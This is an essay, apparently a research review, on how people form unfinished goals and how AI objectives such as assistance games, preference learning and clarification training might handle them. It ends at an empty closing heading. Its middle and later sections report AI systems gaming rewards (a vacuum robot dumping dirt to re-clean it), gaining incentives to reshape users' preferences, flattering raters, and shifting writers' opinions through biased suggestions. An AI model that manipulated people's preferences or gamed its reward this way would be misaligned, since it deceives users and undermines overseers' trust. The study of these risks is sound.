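Environmental economists often ask people what they would pay to protect a forest or a reef, and have measured how deliberation affects the values people state. Kenter, Reed and Fazey report in *The Deliberative Value Formation model* that researchers increasingly think people have no ready-made values for such complex goods and have to form them by deliberating and learning.

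Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*, studied British divers and sea anglers. They surveyed 1,683 people online and then held 11 workshops of about four hours each. Of the 130 people who attended, 95 had also completed the survey. The researchers excluded 43 of these, mainly for giving protest answers, such as refusing to pay because they thought the money should come from taxes. That left 52 people.

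Each person valued four imaginary marine sites at each of five stages. The sites differed in sea bed, wildlife, distance from the person's home and fishing rules. In the survey, people stated the largest one-off donation they would make to protect each site, and the average was £8.86.

The workshops began with about 40 minutes of information and discussion about marine life. People then stated their own donations again, and the average was £9.22. Next, they discussed in groups what would be a fair donation to ask of divers and anglers, and the average fell to £5.72.

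In the second half, people told stories about places that mattered to them. One diver, an atheist, said one dive had felt like being in a cathedral. People also picked the five values most important to them from a long list that included freedom, honesty and wealth, and then valued four new sites. Their own donations averaged £7.28 and their fair prices £4.30, which was 51% below the average in the survey.

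Most of that fall does not show that people came to value the sea less, because a fair price to ask of everyone differs from the most that one person would give. The better comparison is between the two rounds of individual donations in the workshops, which fell by 21%, from £9.22 to £7.28. But people valued different sites the second time and had a group discussion in between, and no comparison group valued the sites twice without telling stories.

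The clearest sign that people formed preferences was a change in how they valued different habitats. Their offers hardly depended on the type of sea bed in the survey, but nine types made a significant difference in the workshops. Since people offered little more on average after the first discussion, they seem to have become more discriminating and not just more generous. They may have refined their preferences, but experienced divers may instead have learned which habitats matter most to the sea life they already cared about.

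Other results suggest discovery. The importance of wrecks, vulnerable species and distance from home stayed about the same throughout, which Kenter and colleagues take as a sign of well-defined preferences. Fair prices also matched how much the sites contributed to people's well-being, whereas individual donations did not. The well-being ratings people gave in the survey did not change significantly in the workshops. Kenter and colleagues conclude that the workshops brought out values that were already important to people.

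Most participants felt more confident about their answers in the workshops than in the survey. This is some evidence that they had thought more carefully, but four hours of friendly discussion could have made them confident in almost any answer. Every workshop also presented the information before the stories. If half the participants had heard the stories first, the researchers could have checked whether the order affected the prices, as it affects Joan's aims.

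### If deliberation includes trying things out

The workshop participants could deliberate by talking, without going diving, because most had already tried what they were discussing. Among the divers in the survey, 42% had made more than 500 dives, and the anglers had fished for 32 years on average. Joan at 20 lacks that kind of experience, and a four-hour discussion would not teach her what it is like to love playing in a quartet.

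If cases like Joan's occur, an ideal-adviser theory cannot identify a single best life for every person. The theory could instead use many advisers. Something is then good for Joan if every adviser who reached her own views in an acceptable way would want it for Joan, and reasonable for Joan to choose if some of them would. This version rules out giving up music and permits both the quartet and the solo life. But it abandons Smith's hope that every rational adviser would tell Joan the same thing at 20, and it needs rules about which ways of forming views are acceptable that do not come from the advisers themselves.

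Reflective equilibrium needs less change. People who use it already expect to revise their principles in light of new judgements, such as those a person forms over a year of playing the violin. They only have to give up the idea that each person has a single equilibrium fixed in advance, and admit that a person can reach an equilibrium with the help of an app that has distorted her judgement.

Street's constructivism can easily accommodate new goals, because what follows from Joan's standpoint can change as her standpoint does. At 20 she has a reason to make music but none to prefer a quartet, and at 30 she may have both. But because reasons depend on a person's standpoint, Street has little basis for criticising someone whose judgements all support a goal she acquired by using a tool. Few people's judgements are that consistent. If Joan still thinks that music should move people, she already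 has a reason to distrust a score that measures only accuracy. A Kantian constructivist can add that Joan has certain duties whichever instrument she learned first, though these don't determine which one she should learn.

On any of these theories, Joan has good reason at 20 to borrow both instruments for a few months before she commits to five years with either. If her first weeks with one would affect how she hears the other, she can alternate between them, but she cannot find out what she would have wanted with no training.

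## Specifying an objective for an AI system when the user's goal is unfinished

A developer who trains an AI system to help Joan has to choose an objective for it, even if Joan has borrowed two instruments and put off choosing between them, because training consists of rewarding some results over others. If all Joan wants so far is "to make music", it is unclear which results the developer should reward. Most methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that the user already has a finished goal, and they differ in how the system learns that goal.

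### Written and inferred rewards

The simplest method is to write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions. The system then learns to maximize the total. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The owner wrote a bad rule, but she knew all along that she wanted a clean floor.

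Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the need to write a rule. An algorithm watches what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If she makes coffee every morning, it infers that coffee is worth something to her. Since people make mistakes, researchers often assume that the probability of choosing an option *c* rises with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

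The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. If β is 1 and a woman values a funny birthday invitation at 2 and a plain one at 1, she should choose the funny one about 73% of the time. If she chooses each half the time, the algorithm assigns them equal value.

A user choosing between two invitation designs may have no view about which is better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a preferential gap, which a single utility number for each option cannot represent. A slightly nicer border on one invitation may not settle the choice for her. They suggest giving each option a range of values instead, which would at least record that she has not decided.

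Developers of chatbots often use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that the preferences in the data stay fixed after developers collect them, while users and the world continue to change.

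### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the person and the robot should work out the objective together. They described this as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has seven parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
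- Θ, the possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what the human wants.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive for their actions in state s.
- P₀, the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, the human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. They try to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. Since this reward depends on θ, they both do better if the human teaches the robot about θ and the robot learns.

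In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that initially treated every θ as equally likely would infer that θ was below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

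She can teach the robot this way only because she knows θ. Suppose she has never thought about how much she likes paperclips, and any θ from 0.3 to 0.7 would fit everything else she cares about. She might make one of each to see which she finds more useful. The robot would treat her experiment as a message about θ and make 50 of each. That happens to be safe, because 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, whereas 90 paperclips could be worth as little as 27. But the robot would have misunderstood her experiment, which was meant to help her find out what she prefers.

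Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a version of the game in which the person starts out unsure of her own preferences and learns them over time. This version would suit the camera buyer, who had to borrow two lenses to find out which kind of picture she preferred. It is still a model of discovery, because the preferences exist before she learns them.

A defender could also treat the person's tastes as part of the changing state of the world and keep θ as a fixed rule for how much each outcome is worth to someone with those tastes. Stigler and Becker did something similar when they explained a listener's growing love of music by his "music capital". This fails in Joan's case because the rule would have to rank a quartet player's satisfaction against a soloist's, and Joan at 20 has no such rule for the robot to learn. Other models let the reward function itself change, which raises the question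 of whether a system could get more reward by changing it.

Later research has made assistance games much larger but still assumes that the person knows what she wants. Most earlier games had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10⁴⁰⁰ to better reflect the variety of real people's goals. The simulated person still chooses each action based on a reward parameter, θ, that she already has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise defines the objective as known to the human and at first unknown to the robot.

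### Asking for what the user left out

Current work on chatbots that ask questions often relies on the same assumption. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, describe a way to train a language model to ask more useful questions about a picture that someone wants it to produce. They define the value of asking question *a*, after a conversation *h*, as follows:

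V(a | h) = E[max E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max E[U(y) | h]

Here *o* is the user's answer, *y* is the description from which the system makes the picture, and U(y) is how much the result is worth to her. Each "max" picks the best available *y*. The value of a question is therefore how much its answer is expected to improve the result. By the same measure, the trial of the two lenses was worth 3.2 to the camera buyer.

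Suppose someone asks an AI system for a picture of a family at breakfast, to advertise a table. The picture is worth 10 to her if the table is made of the right wood and 4 if it is not, and the system thinks oak and pine are equally likely. Guessing gives an expected value of 7, so asking about the wood is worth 3. If two foods are also equally likely, but the wrong one would lower the value only from 10 to 9, asking about the food is worth 0.5.

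To train the model, Pranav M R and colleagues start with a detailed description of a photograph. They hide between 1 and 15 of its details and turn the rest into a short request. A second language model, which can see the full description, plays the user and answers questions. The first model's reward is the share of hidden details it recovers, so recovering three of four earns 0.75.

When the system could ask a patient simulated user one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better. In a study with 76 people, the trained system also helped users match a picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

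The people in that study were looking at the picture they had to match, which made their results easy to measure but meant that nobody had an unfinished goal. If the woman with the table has not decided between oak and pine, a question about the wood may still help her by prompting her to decide. The formula cannot count that benefit, because in it her answer only provides information about U and does not change it.

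### Flint and "something bigger"

Flint objects that assistance games in general assume people have a fixed intention and only need to communicate it. A system that had learned his objective while he was pitching the wind monitor would have kept writing to funders after he stopped wanting a company.

Flint proposes that the person and the system should try to align their intentions with "something that is bigger than either of us". One reader replied that Flint's examples show only that a system should allow for changes in people's intentions, not that there is anything bigger for those intentions to match. A system could handle such changes more simply by checking from time to time what the user now wants.

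Flint answered that by "bigger" he meant whatever causes a person's intentions to develop as they do. He added that events outside a person's head help determine what she will want later, so nobody could work it out just by examining her brain today. This is a good reason not to treat one reading of her intentions as final. But the causes of people's intentions include advertising, tiredness and the Fitbits that kept John and Shelley away from the opera, and a system has no reason to serve something just because it shapes what people intend.

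Flint also offers a different justification. He thinks researchers who want AI systems to remain open to later correction are assuming that people can slowly bring their intentions into line with what is actually good. He does not claim that this is true. If it were, the good would be worth serving in a way that a mere cause is not. But people's changes of mind do not show that they are getting closer to the good, and Joan would change her mind in different directions depending on which instrument she learned first. Another reader remarked that alignment is hard to discuss without naming something to align with, and Flint agreed that he did not have precise words for it.

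### A user who cannot yet ask for a cat

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, have a more concrete proposal. They train language models on simulated users who begin with vague requests and can't answer questions about the details. They write Iₜ for the user's intents at turn *t*, meaning the requirements she is aware of. The set can grow but never shrink:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

At each turn there are also some possible refinements, N(Iₜ), which are each one step more specific than something already in the set. The function φ(r, v) equals 1 if the system's reply *r* asks directly about a refinement *v* or includes an example that satisfies it, and 0 if not. The user's intents then change by this rule:

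Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v in N(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, v) = 1}

Suppose a user asks for a poem that includes an animal, and this intent can be refined to "a pet" and then to "a cat". The system writes a poem about a dog. A dog is a pet, so she realises that she wants a pet, and "a pet" joins the set of intents she can express. She can now ask for another type of pet, but she cannot yet ask for a cat. If the system asks "What type of pet?", she has no answer. If it writes a poem about a cat, or asks whether she would like one, "a cat" joins the set too.

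Replies that mention something close to what the user wants also help her discover it. Each related example adds 0.25 to a score, and when the score passes a threshold, the user moves from being unaware of an intent to having a vague sense of it, or from a vague sense to full awareness. The threshold for each intent is a random number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.4 for "a cat", a reply that mentions a rabbit and a hamster scores 0.5 and gives the user a vague sense of what she wants. Another reply that mentions two more pets makes her fully aware that she wants a cat.

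The system earns 1 point for each intent that joins the set. It loses 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) over a limit, which was 250 for most of the training, to a maximum loss of 1 point. With a 250-token limit, a 650-token reply scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it adds one intent and −0.4 if it adds none.

Kim and colleagues get the list of possible intents from an existing story, article or drawing. A language model lists the work's specific features, makes them gradually vaguer (from "tabby cat" to "cat" to "pet"), and arranges them in trees with the vaguest at the top. The simulated user starts near the top and moves down. So in the example, somebody had already written the poem about the cat before the simulated user asked for one.

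This fixes the simulated user's goal before the conversation begins. She can come to want a cat after seeing enough rabbits and hamsters, but never a rabbit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they "model discovery rather than construction", and that their system can only bring up possibilities that users are already disposed towards. They add that real users may start with no direction and construct what they want through the conversation. In both this method and the one for asking better questions, researchers start with something complete and hide parts of it, but Kim and colleagues also hide those parts from the simulated user.

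A model that assumes people discover goals they already have might still produce a system that helps them refine those goals. The woman with the invitation could benefit from seeing a funny version and a plain one whether or not she already has a hidden preference between them. The developers need a fixed target to calculate a reward, but a system that shows people options might also help those who have no such target, depending on how real users respond.

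### Results with simulated and real users

Kim and colleagues trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. They scored each system by how many intents it helped the simulated user discover, excluding intents that every system found or that none found. In creative writing, the original Qwen model scored 35.2%, or 39.0% when instructed to help users discover their intents. The best trained version scored 45.2% and wrote about a third less than the instructed one.

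The results were weaker elsewhere. In technical writing, the best trained version of Llama scored 49.0%, compared with 49.1% for the original model. Giving Llama instructions without training it lowered its scores, because it mainly asked questions the simulated users could not answer. The rules of the simulation guarantee that such questions fail, so this result does not show that they fail with real people. Kim and colleagues found that the trained system kept its lead when they changed the language model that played the user, but every version of that user came from the same kind of tree.

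In a user study, 75 people wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen (original, instructed or trained). Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the instructed version. If each group had 25 people, the trained version led the original by one person and the instructed version by three. Its users also rated their writing higher and took less time. Some said that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

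A user who felt that the system anticipated her thoughts may already have had the preference, or she may have formed it when she saw the suggestion. The ratings measure only how pleased people were, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

Kim and colleagues found that people went back on an earlier intent in only 4 of the 75 conversations. In one, the user asked for free verse and then wanted the poem to rhyme. The low count supports their assumption that intents accumulate, at least for a writing task that took about 15 minutes. It is weaker evidence about projects such as Flint's, in which the plan to start a company was questioned only after much other work.

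### Finishing the work too early

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep, and the broom keeps going until the room floods. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI alignment has a "Fantasia problem". People often bring a vague idea to an AI system but phrase it as an instruction. The system treats the instruction as complete and makes decisions the user has not yet made.

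The film is a weak example of this because Mickey would have objected to a flood at any time. The broom is more like the vacuum-cleaning robot, which followed a bad rule for a goal its owner already had. The woman who has to speak at her grandfather's funeral is a better example. Suppose she asks an AI system for a speech before thinking about what she wants to say, and it writes a polished one about his career at the shipyard.

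Jo and colleagues describe three ways in which this can go wrong, and suggest how to measure each:

1. Premature execution means doing the work before the user has formed her intent. The measure multiplies how firmly the system commits itself, how unclear the user is, and how much she later has to revise, and adds this up over the conversation.
2. False satisfaction means that she is pleased at the time but worse off in the long run. The measure is how far her satisfaction falls after the conversation ends.
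3. Anchoring means that an early suggestion limits what she goes on to consider. The measure is how closely the final version resembles the system's earlier ones.

Suppose the system commits fully, which counts as 1, the woman's clarity is 0.2 out of 1, and she later rewrites 30 lines. The score for premature execution is 1 × (1 − 0.2) × 30 = 24. If she reads the speech out without changing a word, the score is 0, although Jo and colleagues say that settling for a poor result is worse than having to revise one. Likewise, similarity between the first draft and the final speech doesn't by itself show whether the draft was good or she couldn't depart from it.

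Their solution is to match the system's help to the stage the user has reached. The system infers what kind of task she is doing, what stages people normally go through in it, and which stage she is at. Near the start, it might ask the speaker what she wants people to remember about her grandfather, and once she has an outline, it might write a full draft. The screen shows her the stage the system has inferred, and she can go back to an earlier one.

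Jo and colleagues offer this as a plan for research, not a finished system, and the funeral speech shows a weakness in it. The woman found out that she did not want a speech about the shipyard by writing one and reading it aloud. If the system held back every draft until she had settled on a theme, she would lose what helped her settle on one. Kim and colleagues' system would show her drafts early. A sensible compromise might be to show her several short, rough openings, which would give her something to react to without writing the whole speech for her.

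### People who just want it done

Many users do not want help forming a goal. Someone who needs a note telling a plumber that the front door sticks may not have decided whether the note should be friendly or businesslike, and may not care. Her goal is unfinished in that respect, but she does not want to finish it, so asking her about the tone would only waste her time.

Jo and colleagues recognise the problem. They say that people differ in how much effort they will put up with, and that encouraging reflection may be unwelcome. They propose that the system minimise the expected cost of a wrong response plus λ times the cost of finding out more, where the developer chooses λ. Suppose a wrong response costs 10, and the system has a 0.3 chance of giving one if it answers immediately and a 0.1 chance if it first asks a question that costs 1. If λ is 1, the total is 3 for answering immediately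 and 1 + 1 = 2 for asking, so the system should ask. If λ is 3, the total for asking rises to 1 + 3 = 4, so it should answer immediately.

A wrong tone in the plumber's note would do almost no harm, so the system should write the note immediately unless λ is tiny. The formula is less helpful when a student asks for the answers to her maths homework. She wants to finish quickly, but if she learns nothing she may fail her exam. If she already wants to pass, getting the answers quickly is a bad way to achieve that, and the system can tell her so without any theory of how people form goals. If she does not care about the exam, counting her ignorance as a harm means using the developer's view of what is good for her.

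Users could say how much they want to decide themselves. The woman with the note could write "just do it", and the student could ask for hints. But people often prefer whatever is easier now, as Jo and colleagues point out, so some students will ask for answers and regret it. Overriding such requests would help those students but annoy an engineer who sends the same maths problem because she needs the result for work. Jo and colleagues use the student and the engineer to show that a system may be unable to tell from the request alone what kind of help someone needs.

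### What the objective could refer to

When a user's goal is unfinished, the system's objective could refer to her current request, the way she forms her goal, or the standards of a role such as assistant.

A system that serves the present request can show the user its guesses about what she wants. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for "a TODO app". Before writing any code, the system tells her that it will build the app in JavaScript and HTML and that she will be able to add and delete items, and she can correct this description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even a reward function can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. A reward function is less suitable for a system that helps someone for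 years, because her request this week is a poor guide to what she will want later.

The objective could instead be what Joan would want if she knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial answer because it covers people who learn new facts or discover what they enjoy. It does not cover what they call genuine value change, after which a person's preferences are different but no better informed. In Joan's case, the system would have two possible objectives and no reason to choose between them.

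A developer could avoid picking a target by rewarding the system for helping the user form her goal well. The developer would then need a way to measure how well she formed it. Kim and colleagues count the intents a user discovers, which makes sense in a simulation where the correct intents already exist. With a real user, a system would get more reward if she ended up with thirty requirements than with ten, even if she would have been just as happy with the ten. Rules about how she forms her goal, such as the rule against deceiving Joan, are safer. A developer can check whether the system follows them without knowing what she will end up wanting, but the system can't use them to decide which alternative to show her first.

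Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, this means living up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think developers already do something like this without saying so. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge how well each answer follows the instructions, so their ratings reflect what they think makes a good answer rather than what they want from life.

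For the funeral speech, reasonable standards might be that the system invents nothing about the grandfather, says what it has assumed, offers another approach if she seems unsure, and writes the speech if she insists. The system can meet all of these standards without knowing which speech she will prefer, even if that is not yet determined. This is an advantage over an assistance game, in which the robot's success depends entirely on how well its actions suit a θ that already exists.

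A system held to the standards of a role still has to consider the user's goals. A good assistant is helpful, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the other person's goals. If the speaker's goal goes no further than "to honour him", the system still has to decide what would help. The ideal of a good assistant is also vague, so somebody has to specify it, in Richardson's sense, before a developer can train a system to meet it.

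The people who negotiate the standards may also disagree about how to specify them. Almost everyone would agree that an assistant should not invent facts about a dead man, but teachers may want it to make students work for their answers, while an engineer wants hers immediately. Separate standards for a tutor and an engineering assistant would satisfy both, but a general assistant has to serve students and engineers through the same interface.

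## The risk that a system which helps form a goal also steers it

An AI system that shows the speaker several rough openings may help her decide how to honour her grandfather, but it also determines which openings she sees. If three are about his jokes and only one is about the shipyard, she may be more likely to choose the jokes. This matters more if training rewards the system for pleasing her, because it can then earn that reward either by serving the goal she has or by leading her to one that is easier to serve.

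### When a system can change the reward function

In an assistance game, the person's reward parameter θ never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

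- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible states of the person that affect how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the system's possible actions.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the reward for a step, as judged by a person in state θ.

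Because T depends on the system's action, the system can change θ. The same step can then earn one reward under the person's earlier θ and a different one under her later θ, and the model does not specify which reward should count.

Suppose an AI system plans a student's evenings for three months. She enjoys pop concerts, and a month of them is worth 6 to her, so three months are worth 18. The system could instead spend the first month teaching her to love opera. That month is worth 0 to her, but she would then spend two months at the opera, each worth 10 to her. This plan is worth 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 if each month is judged by the preferences she has at the time. If every month is judged by her original preferences, a month of opera is worth only 1, and the plan is worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

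A system that maximises the first total will change her preferences whether or not she wants it to. One that maximises the second will take her to pop concerts, even if she is like Callard's music student, who is bored by opera but hopes to love it one day.

If online slot machines replaced the opera and all the numbers stayed the same, many people who would be happy for the system to teach her opera would object to the plan. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that telling a different story about one of their examples can make the influence seem desirable, although the mathematics is the same. We therefore can't tell from the rewards alone which changes are acceptable.

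The system's incentive to change her also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two months, the concerts are worth 12 and the opera plan 10, so a system planning that far ahead would leave her preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that can get a higher average reward from a changed person will always have an incentive to change her if it plans far enough ahead. But planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the risk. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, so a short-sighted system may use it where a more far-sighted one would not.

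### Eight standards for the same three months

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should do. To apply them to the student, suppose that without the system she would still go to concerts, value them at 4 a month, and keep the same preferences. If she became an opera lover, she would value a month of concerts at 3 with the system's help and 2 without it. She would still value the month of lessons at 0.

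| Standard | What the system should do | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise value by her preferences in each month | Opera |
| Final reward | Maximise value by her preferences at the end | Opera |
| Initial reward | Maximise value by her preferences at the start | Concerts |
| Natural shifts | Maximise value by the preferences she would have had without the system | Concerts |
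| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward without altering how her preferences develop | Concerts |
| Myopic reward | Maximise value in the present month only | Concerts |
| Privileged reward | Maximise value by preferences the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer |
| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as no system, by every set of preferences she could come to have | Concerts |

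ParetoUD rejects the opera plan because it scores 2 under her original preferences, while having no system scores 12. If several plans pass, it also rules out any plan for which there is an alternative that is better under one set of preferences and no worse under the others.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight standards either risk encouraging influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical. Under ParetoUD, doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. Judging a system by people's initial preferences does not guarantee that it will leave those preferences unchanged. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

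Some of these standards roughly describe existing systems. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time standard, since users click based on their preferences at the time. Chatbot training often resembles the final standard, because people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater.

Developers may also need to know why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences but perhaps ignore others. Suppose a user approves of 8 out of 10 similar decisions in January and 3 out of 10 in June. The system should give more weight to her June answers if she has been working out her view, but average the two sets if her answers vary randomly. If it averaged them after her view had changed,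 it would get 5.5 out of 10, which may not match her view at any time.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, builds on this model. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, so they want a system to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate that, within limits on how it changes her. They divide her preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, and represent her beliefs separately. They also distinguish what the system does from how its designers let it present things, since either can influence her.

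They propose five conditions:

1. Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the layers of her preferences over time.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end.
3. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind her preferences are not expected to grow.
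5. Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

To measure coherence, researchers could ask the student what she feels like doing tonight and what she hopes to care about in five years, and record how often the answers conflict. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices that each layer would favour. But a student who is trying to love opera feels this conflict because she is trying to change. The system could reduce the conflict and improve the score either by helping her enjoy opera or by talking her out of the ambition.

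Asking people whether they endorse what happened is easy, but their answers may not mean much. The slot-machine player may be delighted with her new hobby. Carlsmith's complaint that self-ratification is too easy to obtain applies to her, and the endorsement condition has much the same weakness as the final-reward standard.

Bounded influence has a more exact formula. The divergence at time *t* is:

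Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran limit both the size of Δ(t) at each step and its total over time. Suppose the student's expected liking for opera is 7 out of 10 with the system, 6 with a human tutor and 1 with no help. The divergence is 1 if the baseline is the tutor and 6 if the baseline is no help. Researchers could estimate these averages by randomly assigning students to the system, a tutor or no help, but they could not find out what a particular student who used the system would have come to like with a tutor.

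The formula can also miss a large influence because it compares expected values. If a system is equally likely to raise her liking by 3 points or lower it by 3, the expected value stays the same and the divergence is 0. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the full range of ways her preferences might develop, so it would count this as influence.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest condition to measure, at least where the facts are clear. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score as one measure. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If the student is 80% sure that the opera house has no cheap tickets, and it does, her score is 0.8² = 0.64. If the system corrects her and she lowers her estimate to 10%, her score improves to 0.01. However, the system could satisfy this condition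 and still steer her, for example by telling her about the cheap tickets without mentioning that the opera lasts four hours.

Kanwal and Tran do not give a formula for their condition on empowerment. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect which future states she can reach. This can be measured in a small simulation, but it is very difficult to measure in a student's life. Keeping a student's options open can also conflict with what she wants, because practising the violin for five years leaves her less time to become good at something else.

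Kanwal and Tran say that developers must still choose the baselines, measures and limits, and that these choices depend partly on values. They also think the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. This is sensible, since a tool that writes a note to a plumber has little need for a model of its user's deepest commitments.

### Writing assistants and their users' opinions

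Experiments with writing assistants show that AI systems can influence what their users think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. When people paused, suggestions appeared that they could accept word by word.

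*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and were also more likely to share its opinion in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main survey question immediately after the writing task, to make people less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

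In March 2026, a team including Mor Naaman, who also worked on the first study, published two further experiments with more than 2,500 people in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who did not. The effect also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

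Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying that the team warned people about the bias both before and after, but their attitudes still shifted. Warnings may work better when an AI system is openly trying to persuade someone. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some of them first read that its training data favoured the opposing party, and this perceived bias made it less persuasive. People may be more on guard against an opponent in an argument than against a suggested ending to their own sentence. They may also react more strongly to a warning about a rival party than to a general one.

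*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how suggestions influence writers. The researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their own sessions. Writers often started judging suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, and then developed the ideas they had been shown. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. But the writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

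Opinions are not goals, though. One suggestion in the 2026 experiments was that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. A woman persuaded by this may have wanted the government to respect the Constitution all along, in which case her opinion of the death penalty has changed but her goal has not.

To conclude that a writing assistant had changed a writer's goal, we would need to know that she began trying to bring about something different, and kept trying without the assistant. We would also need to rule out that she had only learned about ways to reach the same goal, or discovered a goal she already had. A half-point shift in a survey establishes none of this.

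In *Intention Is All You Need*, Sarkar (2024) claims that AI "supplies intention". He cites a study of 758 consultants, in which most of those with access to ChatGPT kept around 90% of its response in their work. But someone whose only goal was to finish quickly might do the same. He also cites a study in which 293 people wrote short stories, and those who saw even one AI-generated idea wrote stories that were more alike. This is closer to a change in goals, since choosing what a story is about can settle what the writer is trying to do. But the writers may not have cared much about stories they were writing for an experiment.

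A better test would give half of a group of real funeral speakers an assistant that suggests stories about the dead person's work, give the other half one that suggests stories about home life, and then swap the assistants. If the two halves still differed a month later in how they wanted people to remember that person, the first assistant would probably have affected what they wanted. For now, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) is right to say that the ability of recent AI agents to reshape people's preferences is poorly understood.

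### Whether help can be neutral

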